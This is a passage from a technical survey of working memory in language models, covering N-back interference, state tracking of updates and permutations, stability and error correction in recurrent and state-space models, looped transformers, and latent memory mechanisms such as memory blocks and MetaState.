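Gong applied this at every layer to all the earlier letters except the target. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it halves the part of each hidden state that identifies the letter and leaves the rest unchanged, including information about the letter's position.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads* | −0.32 |
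| Disable the top ten heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove all of the other letters' identity | +0.46 |
| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's identity instead* | −1.54 |

*N = 2 and 3 only. The other rows cover N = 2 to 4.

Blurring the other letters improved d′ in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N. It cut the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9% and hardly changed the hit rate. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's score at N = 2 without blurring.

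Gong explains the difference with a simple model in which the answer depends on one number. Let $s$ be how far apart the target's content pushes that number on matches and non-matches, and $b$ the change in this gap that the other letters cause. Lures make non-matches look like matches, so $b$ is negative. If $\sigma_D$ is the spread due to the other letters and $\sigma_z$ the spread due to everything else, removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the other letters' content gives

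$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{s + (1-\alpha)\,b}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}.$$

With $s = 3$, $b = -1$ and both spreads equal to 1, d′ rises from 1.41 to 2.24 when half the unwanted content is removed. Sharpening one head helps much less, because many other heads also let in unwanted content. The formula also predicts that removing all the unwanted content works best, but in the experiment removing half worked better, and Gong cannot explain why.

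These results show that the identity of the other letters causes many of the errors, which is the central claim of the interference account. They are weaker evidence that the errors come from failed attempts to select the target. A model that only detects whether a letter has appeared recently would also improve, because the intervention leaves the target as the only earlier letter that is still clearly readable. The researcher has to know which letter is the target in order to spare it, so Gong treats the intervention as a test of causes and not as a way to improve models.

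A less targeted intervention helped much less. When Gong repeated the method of Xiong and colleagues, which removes a single direction for letter identity at the answer positions, d′ rose by a median of 0.11. This gain still supports interference, and the method gives the model no information about which letter matters.

Precision does limit a transformer with a single attention layer and nothing after it. Such a layer outputs a weighted average of the letters, and an average with fixed weights can't be used to tell whether two letters are the same, so the comparison has to happen in the attention weights. Gong trained 300 of these models, and their d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. With a second layer and a residual stream, the decline disappeared. The first layer can copy the letter from N positions earlier into the current position, where the second layer can compare the two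 letters directly. Even in the one-layer models, how sharply attention separated neighbouring positions did not predict how often the models incorrectly classified lures as matches.

The 15 pretrained models date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. They had to answer immediately, without writing anything first. Later models might do better at the same N, and the study does not show whether interference would still be what limits them.

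### Old values and new ones

An N-back player has to drop the oldest letter each time a new one arrives. A more direct way to test updating is to replace a piece of information repeatedly and then ask for the latest version. *Unable to Forget* (2025) ran this test on models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of interference and showed no sign of levelling off. The paper attributes the decline to a limited capacity that does not depend on input length.

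Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which old material disrupts memory for newer material. Retroactive interference is the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on conflicting information, and all of them showed more proactive than retroactive interference. People usually show the opposite pattern. The result also seems at odds with the bias towards recent items that Xiong and colleagues found, although the tasks were different. Interference in models therefore resembles human interference in some ways, but which kind is stronger may depend on the test. Another version of the paper, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), notes that the results come from a single type of task and that its explanations of the mechanism are untested.

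In these tests a new value replaces the old one, but an update often changes the old value instead, as when a player gains three points. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test of such updates in *WMIP*. In one prompt, Leo starts with 15 points, Carol gives him 2, and he then loses 2 and another 3. The model must give his total, 12, in at most 16 tokens, and the instructions ask for only the number.

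Across 18 models, accuracy was 84.9% on questions that needed a single calculation and 31.7% on the main test, which had three, five or seven updates. Accuracy kept falling on longer sequences, to 0.8% with 100 updates. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, answered 56 of the 60 main questions correctly but only 21 of 140 on sequences of ten or more updates.

Some failures came from the token limit rather than from tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because it reached the 16-token limit every time before giving its answer. With 512 tokens and a scoring rule that counted the last number in the reply, it answered all 60 correctly. Across all models, these changes raised accuracy from 31.7% to 51%, and an instruction to work step by step raised it to 88.0%. But cut-off answers don't explain the decline on long sequences. With 100 updates, 329 of the 360 replies contained exactly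 one number, as instructed, and 326 of those were wrong.

Interference probably contributed here too. In one control, the updates affected only other people, so the right answer was the person's starting number. Nine of the models gave 95 single-number answers about one such person, and 86 were wrong. When Hou and colleagues asked for a person's score after the second update, 47 of the wrong answers were the score after the first update.

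A model with no written steps to read back could get the answer in at least two ways. It could keep a running total as it reads, or it could wait for the question and then add up all of Leo's gains and losses. Hou and colleagues point out that a final answer can't show which method the model used. The second method is especially easy in their test because the order of the gains and losses doesn't affect the total.

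### Three objects and four swaps

When updates rearrange objects, the result can depend on the order of the updates. Suppose three objects start as ABC. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks problems by what their updates can do. In the easiest class, values never change once written, as with the letters in an N-back sequence. In the next class, new values replace old ones regardless of what the old ones were. In harder classes, the result of an update can depend on the current state, as when objects swap places. Hou and colleagues' results fit this ranking, since the models got 90% of questions right when each update simply assigned a new colour, location or status, though those questions also needed a different kind of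 answer.

Consider four swaps of the objects ABC: the first two, the last two, the first two, and the last two again. A model that carries the current state forward would go through

$$\text{ABC} \to \text{BAC} \to \text{BCA} \to \text{CBA} \to \text{CAB}.$$

Alternatively, it could combine the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together move the front object to the back, and so do the last two. Doing this twice turns ABC into CAB, the same answer in two rounds of work instead of four.

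The difference matters for a transformer because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If it carries the state forward one swap at a time, each swap takes another layer, so 12 layers can handle about 12 swaps. If it merges neighbouring groups, the number of swaps it can cover doubles with each layer, and seven layers are enough for 100 swaps ($2^7 = 128$). Writing $a_t$ for the rearrangement at token $t$, the state at that token after layer $\ell$ would be

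$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1} = a_{t-2^{\ell}+1}\cdots a_t.$$

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested which method transformers learn. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after each step in a sequence of 100 rearrangements. They then changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and restored the original hidden states at a chosen layer for an opening stretch of tokens. The stretch needed to bring back the original answer should grow by about one token per layer if the model updates the state step by step, and roughly double with each layer if it merges groups of rearrangements.

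The share of states that a linear probe could read grew about exponentially with depth, as merging predicts. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking in any of the models.

As a shortcut, some models first computed in their early layers whether the overall permutation was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used merging to choose among the rest. Each swap changes a permutation from even to odd or back, so after four swaps the order of three objects must be one of the even ones: ABC, BCA or CAB. Models that used this shortcut tended to do worse on long sequences than models that only merged. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples.

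Merging lies somewhere between carrying a state forward and starting again from the text. In the example, to find the order after the fourth swap, the model uses the combined effect of the first two swaps, which it computed at the second token and stored in the cache. The text never states that combined effect. If the model were carrying the state forward, it would use the order after the third swap instead.

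However, these models were small and were trained specifically on permutations. Li and colleagues leave open whether models track situations in ordinary language the same way.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models on prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes at that last word predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes also could not decode the contents of the affected boxes at the words describing each change.

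The model therefore seems to collect the relevant information only once the sentence has identified the box. It doesn't replay the changes in order at that point, since the box's earlier contents didn't become decodable in earlier layers than its final contents. When an object is removed, the model gives it a tag that suppresses it in every box, not just the one it came from. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of mistakes, which they then observed.

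They suspect that their models behave differently from those of Li and colleagues because their prompts name every object that could be the answer. A model can find "watch" in the prompt and either suppress it or leave it, without representing the whole set of boxes. After a long series of swaps, the final order isn't written anywhere in the prompt, so the model has to compute it.

### Memory or reading

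In all these tests, the whole sequence stays in the context window. Hou and colleagues tell the model in their prompts that it can't refer back to the initial state, although it can still attend to that state. The tests may therefore measure how well a model searches visible text and combines what it finds, rather than how well it remembers.

The same objection applies to an earlier study with a more favourable verdict, *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022). The study used short stories in which someone writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. It measured GPT-2's surprisal, $-\log_2 P(w)$, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability. With lists of ten nouns, average surprisal on the second reading was 2% of its value on the first when the list was unchanged, 58% when the same nouns were in a new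 order, and 96% when the nouns were new. Neither longer lists nor a gap of up to 435 tokens made much difference. Armeni and colleagues concluded that transformers had learned "something akin to a working memory system", whereas an LSTM had a less precise memory that faded sooner.

Gong tested the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and its d′ was 2.08 at N = 2 and about 0 at N = 6. The model can repeat ten nouns in order after several hundred words, but it can't detect whether a letter matches the one six lines earlier. To repeat a list, it only has to find the current word's earlier occurrence and copy what came next. In the N-back task, finding an earlier occurrence leads it to the lure, a matching letter at the wrong distance. The limit therefore depends on how the model has to select an item, as well as on how many items there are and how far back they go.

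Defenders of the comparison between models and people reply that human limits may also arise at retrieval. On interference accounts of human memory, items often remain available but compete when a person needs one of them. Timkey and Linzen, in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, describe a similar idea from research on reading, that people retrieve earlier words by searching for certain features, and other words with those features interfere. Earlier work had found attention patterns consistent with this effect in specialised heads of GPT-2. Gong adds that researchers can't tell from a person's wrong answer whether the person retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one, but in a model they can examine the two steps separately.

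The reply is a good reason not to dismiss interference in models just because the text is still available, but it doesn't make the human and model tasks equivalent. A person in an N-back experiment has to remember the letters because they disappear from the screen, and would probably make few lure errors if the letters were written on a card. The models make those errors even though the letters are still in their context. A transformer's cache stores the letters automatically, so the tests measure only how well the model uses them.

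The objection applies less to the merged swaps, because a later token cannot read the combined effect of several swaps directly from the text. But the evidence for merged swaps comes from models trained for that purpose, and the pretrained models that Tang and colleagues studied worked without any such intermediate result.

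## Models that carry a hidden state forward

During a memory test, a transformer can access the earlier text directly, but a recurrent network has only its hidden state. If the recurrent network can still use a piece of information a thousand tokens later, its state must have retained that information.

Researchers also call designs "recurrent" when they repeat some computation without passing a state from one written token to the next. These designs differ in what they keep, so the same stability measurement can indicate forgetting in one and something harmless in another.

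### What each design passes on

Recurrence over tokens is the classic kind. The new state depends on the old state and the current token, for example through

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t).$$

State-space models such as Mamba, and models with linear attention, leave out the tanh and use an affine update,

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t),$$

in which the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a term that depends only on the token. Computers can process a long text in parallel with updates of this form, which makes the models efficient. In the simplest linear attention, the state is itself a matrix, and each token adds the product of its value and its key to it. Hybrid models combine such layers with ordinary attention, so they keep a key-value cache as well as a state.

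Looped transformers use recurrence over depth, meaning they run the same layers several times on one token before producing any output. Huginn, a well-known example, starts each token's loop from random numbers.

A third design replaces written reasoning with latent steps. In a method called Coconut, the software feeds the model's hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. After several such steps, the model writes its answer.

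| Design | What it passes on | What it discards | Does the state survive the next output token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, state-space and linear-attention models | A state of fixed size | The earlier tokens | Yes |
| Hybrids | A state of fixed size and a key-value cache | Little, within the attention window | Yes |
| Looped transformers | A state from pass to pass, and keys and values to later tokens | The final state | No, only its keys and values do |
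| Latent steps | A hidden state as the next input, and keys and values | The word the model would have written | Only its keys and values do, once the model starts writing |

### Measuring how long a state lasts

The simplest recurrent model has a state of one number and no input:

$$h(t) = a\,h(t-1).$$

After $t$ steps, the original value has been multiplied by $a^t$. With $a = 0.99$, half is left after 69 steps and less than one part in 20,000 after 1,000 steps. With $a = 0.9$, about half is left after seven steps. With $a = 1$, the value never changes, and with $a = 1.01$, it doubles about every 70 steps.

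For a state with many numbers, the state-transition Jacobian, the matrix $J_t = \partial h_t/\partial h_{t-1}$, replaces $a$. It describes how a small change in the old state alters the new one. If two runs start with slightly different states and then read the same tokens, their difference $\delta$ becomes approximately $J_t \cdots J_2 J_1\,\delta$. This difference is the recurrent counterpart of the prompt offset, and it can grow in some directions while shrinking in others.

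The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the long-run growth rate of such differences:

$$\Lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t} \ln \|J_t \cdots J_1\|.$$

In the one-number model, the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln a$, or about −0.01 for $a = 0.99$. Neighbouring states converge when the exponent is negative and separate when it is positive. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that Mamba's exponent is never positive. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.196 for a 96-million-parameter language model that applies self-attention repeatedly, so a small difference between states would grow by about 22% with each repetition. The model still predicted new text almost as well as a GPT-2 model in the same comparison.

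A negative exponent is easy to mistake for forgetting. Consider

$$h(t) = \tanh(2\,h(t-1)).$$

Any positive starting value moves towards 0.96 and any negative one towards −0.96. Both are fixed points, meaning the update leaves them unchanged. Near either of them, a small error shrinks about sixfold per step, so the exponent is about −1.8, far lower than in the model that loses half its trace in 69 steps. Yet the state retains the sign of its starting value indefinitely. The exponent doesn't capture this memory because it describes only tiny differences between states, and the difference between 0.96 and −0.96 is large.

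*Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) proposes a measure of how much a state holds, which none of the measures above captures. It applies to models whose outputs are a matrix times their inputs, where the matrix may itself depend on the inputs. Effective state size is the rank of the block of this matrix that links all inputs before a given token to all outputs from that token on. This rank is the smallest number of values a state would need to carry the earlier inputs' influence on the later outputs. If the one-number model also received inputs, an input at step $s$ would affect the output at step $t$ by $a^{t-s} = a^t \cdot a^{-s}$. Because this splits into a factor for $t$ and a factor for $s$, the rank is 1 whatever $a$ is. Effective state size therefore measures how much a model can carry at once, but not for how long. It correlated strongly with performance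 on a wide range of synthetic tasks.

### Why a stable network forgets

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent model stable if its update $\phi$ is a contraction, meaning that for some fixed $\lambda < 1$,

$$\|\phi(h, x) - \phi(h', x)\| \le \lambda\,\|h - h'\|$$

for every pair of states and every input. Two runs that read the same tokens from some point on then get closer at every step, and after $k$ steps at most $\lambda^k$ of their difference remains. Whatever distinguished the two beginnings fades away.

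It follows that a stable model behaves almost as if it could see only a window of recent tokens. If inputs have a length of at most $B$ and a change in the input changes the state by at most $L$ times as much, the last

$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda} \frac{L B}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}$$

tokens determine the state to within $\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, $LB = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last 917 tokens are enough, whether the text has two thousand tokens or two million. Miller and Hardt conclude that "stable models cannot have long-term memory". A $\lambda$ closer to 1 makes the window longer but doesn't remove the limit.

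Miller and Hardt then trained networks with and without a constraint that keeps them stable. For simple recurrent networks, the constraint made almost no difference on four tasks, which included modelling language and predicting the notes of Bach chorales. For LSTMs, it made no difference on the music but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 95.7 to 113.2. They argue that when a stable and an unstable model do equally well, either the task doesn't require long-term memory or the unstable model doesn't have it. They also found that networks that weren't stable by the strict definition often behaved stably on real data.

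This argument doesn't apply to the model with the two fixed points, because that model isn't a contraction. Starting values of 0.1 and −0.1 move apart. But the model does contract near each fixed point, and this combination makes it useful as a memory because it removes small errors and keeps the two stored values separate.

### Correcting errors without erasing the memory

An affine update can't both preserve a stored bit and correct errors in it. Suppose a model's hidden state is a single number $h$ that stores a bit as +1 or −1. The update $h \to ah + b$ must leave both values unchanged, so $a + b = 1$ and $-a + b = -1$, which gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. If rounding or an imperfect update then moves the state from 1 to 0.9, it stays at 0.9. A smaller $a$ would shrink the error, but it would shrink the distance between the two stored values just as fast.

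Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove this for states of any size. Suppose a model tracks the order of three objects and uses the hidden state $c_g$ for order $g$. Swapping the first two objects twice leaves every order as it was, so an exact tracker must return every $c_g$ to itself. If the combined update over those two swaps is $F(h) = Ah + b$, then $Ac_g + b = c_g$ and $Ac_{g'} + b = c_{g'}$ for any two orders. Subtracting one from the other gives

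$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

The update leaves the differences between the stored orders unchanged. It also leaves an error $\delta$ in those directions unchanged, since $F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + \delta$. Errors in other directions can fade, but they don't make the model confuse two orders. The proof doesn't apply to the tanh update, whose Jacobian depends on the current state, so that update can pull the state towards the nearest $c_g$.

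An affine tracker can still work for a while. Chung and colleagues follow the ratio

$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)},$$

where $R$ is how far hidden states for the same order typically lie from their average, and $M$ is the smallest distance between the averages for two different orders. Both are measured as the model's output layer sees them. Once $q$ passes ½, a state at the typical distance may lie closer to the wrong average. If the distance between averages stays at 1 and each step adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, this happens after about 500 steps.

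The study trained 13 kinds of recurrent model on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. For some of these models, the table gives the longest test sequence at which each was still at least 90% accurate, with one layer and with two. A dash means the model didn't learn the task even at the training lengths.

| Model | Update | Odd or even (1 / 2 layers) | Order of three objects (1 / 2 layers) |
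|---|---|---|---|
| tanh network | Depends on the state | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network | Depends on the state | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Token-gated network | Affine | 1,000 / 700 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 200 |
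| Mamba-3 | Affine | 200 / 300 | – / 60 |
| Mamba | Affine | – / 60 | – / – |

The most informative comparison is between the two gated networks. The one whose gate depends on both the state and the token passed every test. The other network's gate depends only on the token, which makes its update affine, and it passed only some of the tests.

Chung and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden state at step 20 and tracked the resulting error. In the tanh and state-gated networks, the error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps, while in the token-gated network it grew. It also shrank in the Mamba models, but only because everything in their state decays, including the stored order. The shrinking error alone could therefore be mistaken for error correction.

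The point at which $q$ first reached ½ predicted how long a model would keep working, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. The models failed somewhat later, when $q$ was close to 1. In another test, tanh, ReLU and several other nonlinear functions allowed reliable tracking. Rescaling the whole state to a standard length is also nonlinear but did not, so nonlinearity alone is not enough.

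Several affine models passed the odd-or-even test at 1,000 steps, which is consistent with the theorem. The test has only two stored values, and an update can swap them by flipping the state around their midpoint. An error then changes sign at every step without growing, so the answer stays right as long as the error is small. The token-gated network also reached 1,000 steps on the harder task, which is more surprising. Chung and colleagues interpret this as a sign that an affine model can approximate error correction for a limited time.

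These results come from small models on abstract tasks, and the table shows each model's best run after a search over settings. Chung and colleagues don't claim that affine models are bad at language. The practical drawback of making the update depend on the state is that the model loses the parallel computation that made affine models attractive.

### Looped models settle for a different reason

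A looped transformer also has a state that can converge, but it reads the same input on every pass. If $F$ is one pass through the loop and $x$ is the input, a fixed point satisfies

$$z^* = F(z^*; x).$$

*Solve the Loop* (2026) shows that if each pass shrinks distances by a factor $L < 1$ near the fixed point, and the loop starts close enough to that point, its distance from the point after $T$ passes is at most $L^T$ times the original. The paper adds that trained transformer layers may not shrink distances in this way.

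Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether four looped models settle by running them on 256 mathematics problems and measuring how far each layer's output was from its value on the 128th pass. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to a looped design converged quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Each layer in the loop had its own fixed point, so a converged model goes through the same cycle of states on every pass.

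The models that converged all add the original input again on every pass, but Ouro does not. In untrained networks, leaving this step out made every version unstable, though networks that rescaled their hidden states the way Ouro does were unstable even with it. For the converted Llama model, the largest eigenvalue of the linear part of the update had a magnitude of 0.48. If the linear part were the whole update, about 2.5% of a difference in the hidden state would remain after five passes ($0.48^5$).

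A recurrent network that contracted so fast would forget a word within a few tokens. In a looped model, contraction removes the difference between two starting states for the same input. Huginn's starting state is random noise, and the model is designed to forget it. According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), the random start and the repeated input push the model towards a fixed point that depends on the text, and discourage it from memorising a particular number of passes. A prompt about a red boat and one about a blue boat can lead to different fixed points, and further passes won't bring them together, since convergence means only that further passes change each state little.

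Later tokens begin their own loops and read only the keys and values of earlier tokens. Normally the software stores a separate set of keys and values for each pass, so a new token on its third pass reads what earlier tokens stored on their third pass. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the guessing games) studied what happens when the software keeps only the set from the last pass.

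If the states have nearly reached fixed points, the earlier sets should be almost dispensable, and in some models they were. Earlier work had found that sharing the last set hardly changed Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics problems but ruined Ouro's. Huang and colleagues then trained models of 1.6 billion parameters. One trained with a fixed number of passes fell from 50.6% to 21.2% on those problems when it shared the last set. For models trained with varying numbers of passes, chosen by a learned rule, sharing changed the average score over a range of tasks by no more than 0.4 points and cut the cache to one third the size.

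Tokens settle at different times, and not in reading order. In Huginn, the number of passes a token needed before its state changed by less than 2% per pass correlated only weakly with its position in the text (0.14).

Looping changes what later tokens can attend to. The output of the last layer in the loop enters the first layer on the next pass, so a result from late in the loop can reach the keys and values of its early layers, which is impossible in an ordinary transformer. But the hidden state is still not carried over to the next token, so a looped transformer can do more computation on each token without having a longer-lasting memory than other transformers.

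### Latent steps and memory blocks

Latent steps carry a hidden state to the next position and let a model work through a problem without generating text, so they are a natural place to look for working memory.

*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) compares Coconut with its own method, which feeds nothing back. The method puts eight "memory blocks" after a question. Each block contains two special tokens, which are the same for every question, and a marker at each end, for 32 tokens in total. The model processes all the blocks at once and then answers. Information can pass from one block to the next only through attention, as with the filler dots that Brauer and colleagues studied.

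A model must be trained to use such tokens. In the first stage of training, the model had to predict the next step of a written solution after each block. A mask stopped it from reading the other written steps, so it could use only the question and the blocks. In the second stage, it had to give the final answer after every block.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Answer only | Coconut | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
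|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4 | 31.1 | 33.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9 | 36.9 | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 66.9 |

Llama-3.2-1B produced the first token of its answer after 16 milliseconds with memory blocks, 108 with Coconut and 420 with written reasoning. The accuracy lead of memory blocks over Coconut is uncertain, because other researchers had reported 50.6% for Coconut on the same model, while memory blocks reached 43.1% when Aichberger and Hochreiter chose the best checkpoint the same way.

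It is also unclear how much of the gain over answering directly comes from storing information in the blocks. The memory-block model was trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, while the answer-only model was trained on none. Blocks trained only on final answers did much worse than blocks trained in both stages, so the worked solutions account for much of the improvement. Testing a model that was trained on the same solutions but has its blocks removed would help separate the effect of the blocks from the effect of the training data.

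Aichberger and Hochreiter cite changes in the blocks' hidden states as evidence that the blocks work as a memory. These states were nearly identical across questions before training, but came to differ from block to block and from question to question. A linear probe could also predict from a block's hidden state whether the answer given after it would be right, with an AUC of about 0.84. But the hidden state of any token that attends to a question will tend to depend on that question. To test whether the answer depends on the blocks' contents, one could swap their keys and values between two questions and see whether the answer changes to match.

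The same question arises for Coconut's latent steps. In Aichberger and Hochreiter's runs, giving Coconut more latent steps didn't improve its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each step does a further piece of the reasoning. Swapping the steps between questions could also test this idea, with randomly chosen donors as a control, as in *SCIT*.

### A memory for models that write by unmasking

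MetaState adds a true recurrent state to a diffusion language model, which starts with an answer made up entirely of masked tokens and fills it in over many steps, in any order. At each step, the model predicts all the missing tokens, keeps the ones it is most confident about and masks the rest again. The next step receives only the kept tokens, so everything else the model computed is lost, including correct predictions that it masked again.

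Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaState*, gave two such models, LLaDA and Dream, a store of 64 slots with 1,024 numbers each. After every step, a small network reads the model's final hidden states and updates the store $s$:

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1 - z) \odot s_{\text{old}} + z \odot \tilde{s}.$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the proposed new content, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and the gate $z$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each number to replace. Another small network then adds information from the store to the input of the next step. Training changed only these additions, which make up about 0.6% of the parameters.

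Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across four tests of mathematics and programming. The gains were largest for LLaDA before instruction training, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 67.4% to 77.9%. For the instruction-trained LLaDA, the gain on that test averaged 0.8 points over repeated runs, which was less than the variation between runs.

To check whether the extra training data could explain the improvement, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-trained models on the same examples without a store. This helped less in all four comparisons, though for LLaDA the difference was under one point.

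A more direct control sets the store to zero before every step, so that nothing carries over. The two models reacted very differently.

| Average over the four tests | Dream | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| With MetaState | 59.9% | 47.3% |
| With the store zeroed at every step | 59.3% | 35.9% |

Dream kept about 80% of its gain with nothing carried over, so most of its improvement can't come from remembering earlier steps. LLaDA fell well below the original model. Xia and colleagues conclude that LLaDA relies more on the recurrent memory. That may be true, but a drop below the original model also shows that an empty memory does harm, so the result doesn't measure how much the contents of a normal memory help. Giving the model the memory from another problem would be a better comparison.

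Evidence about what the store holds is stronger. Xia and colleagues trained a probe to rank candidate numbers by how likely they were to be intermediate results of the current problem, and looked at results that weren't yet visible in the text. The probe's score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right number, so 1 is perfect. It scored 0.59 for LLaDA, against 0.36 for the best control, and 0.55 for Dream, against 0.35. The store therefore contains results that the model has worked out but not written, even in Dream, where emptying the store has little effect.

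MetaState also seems to help LLaDA keep correct answers it reaches during generation. LLaDA's full prediction was right at some step for 79% of a sample of GSM8K problems, with or without the store, but its final answer was right for 63% without the store and 66% with it.

### A name for a part or for a property

Both papers use "working memory" as the name of a component. Aichberger and Hochreiter, following Baddeley, describe the blocks as a workspace for holding and manipulating information, and Xia and colleagues call their store a persistent working memory. Neither name depends on how the component behaved, so the store would still have been labeled "working memory" in the diagram even if Dream had not used it at all.

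Their experiments do bear on capacity, a property that psychologists would ask about. After both stages of training, the accuracy of the memory-block model stayed near 43% across a wide range of block counts and sizes. Aichberger and Hochreiter count this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the extra blocks add little. Xia and colleagues found small gains from increasing MetaState's store from 32 to 48 slots and small losses from increasing it to 64. The amount of storage did not seem to limit performance in either case, whereas it does in people.

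Chung and colleagues describe their work as state tracking, but their tests come closer to the psychological idea of working memory. Their models cannot look back at earlier inputs, must change the stored value at every step, and fail in a way that can be predicted by measuring how error builds up.
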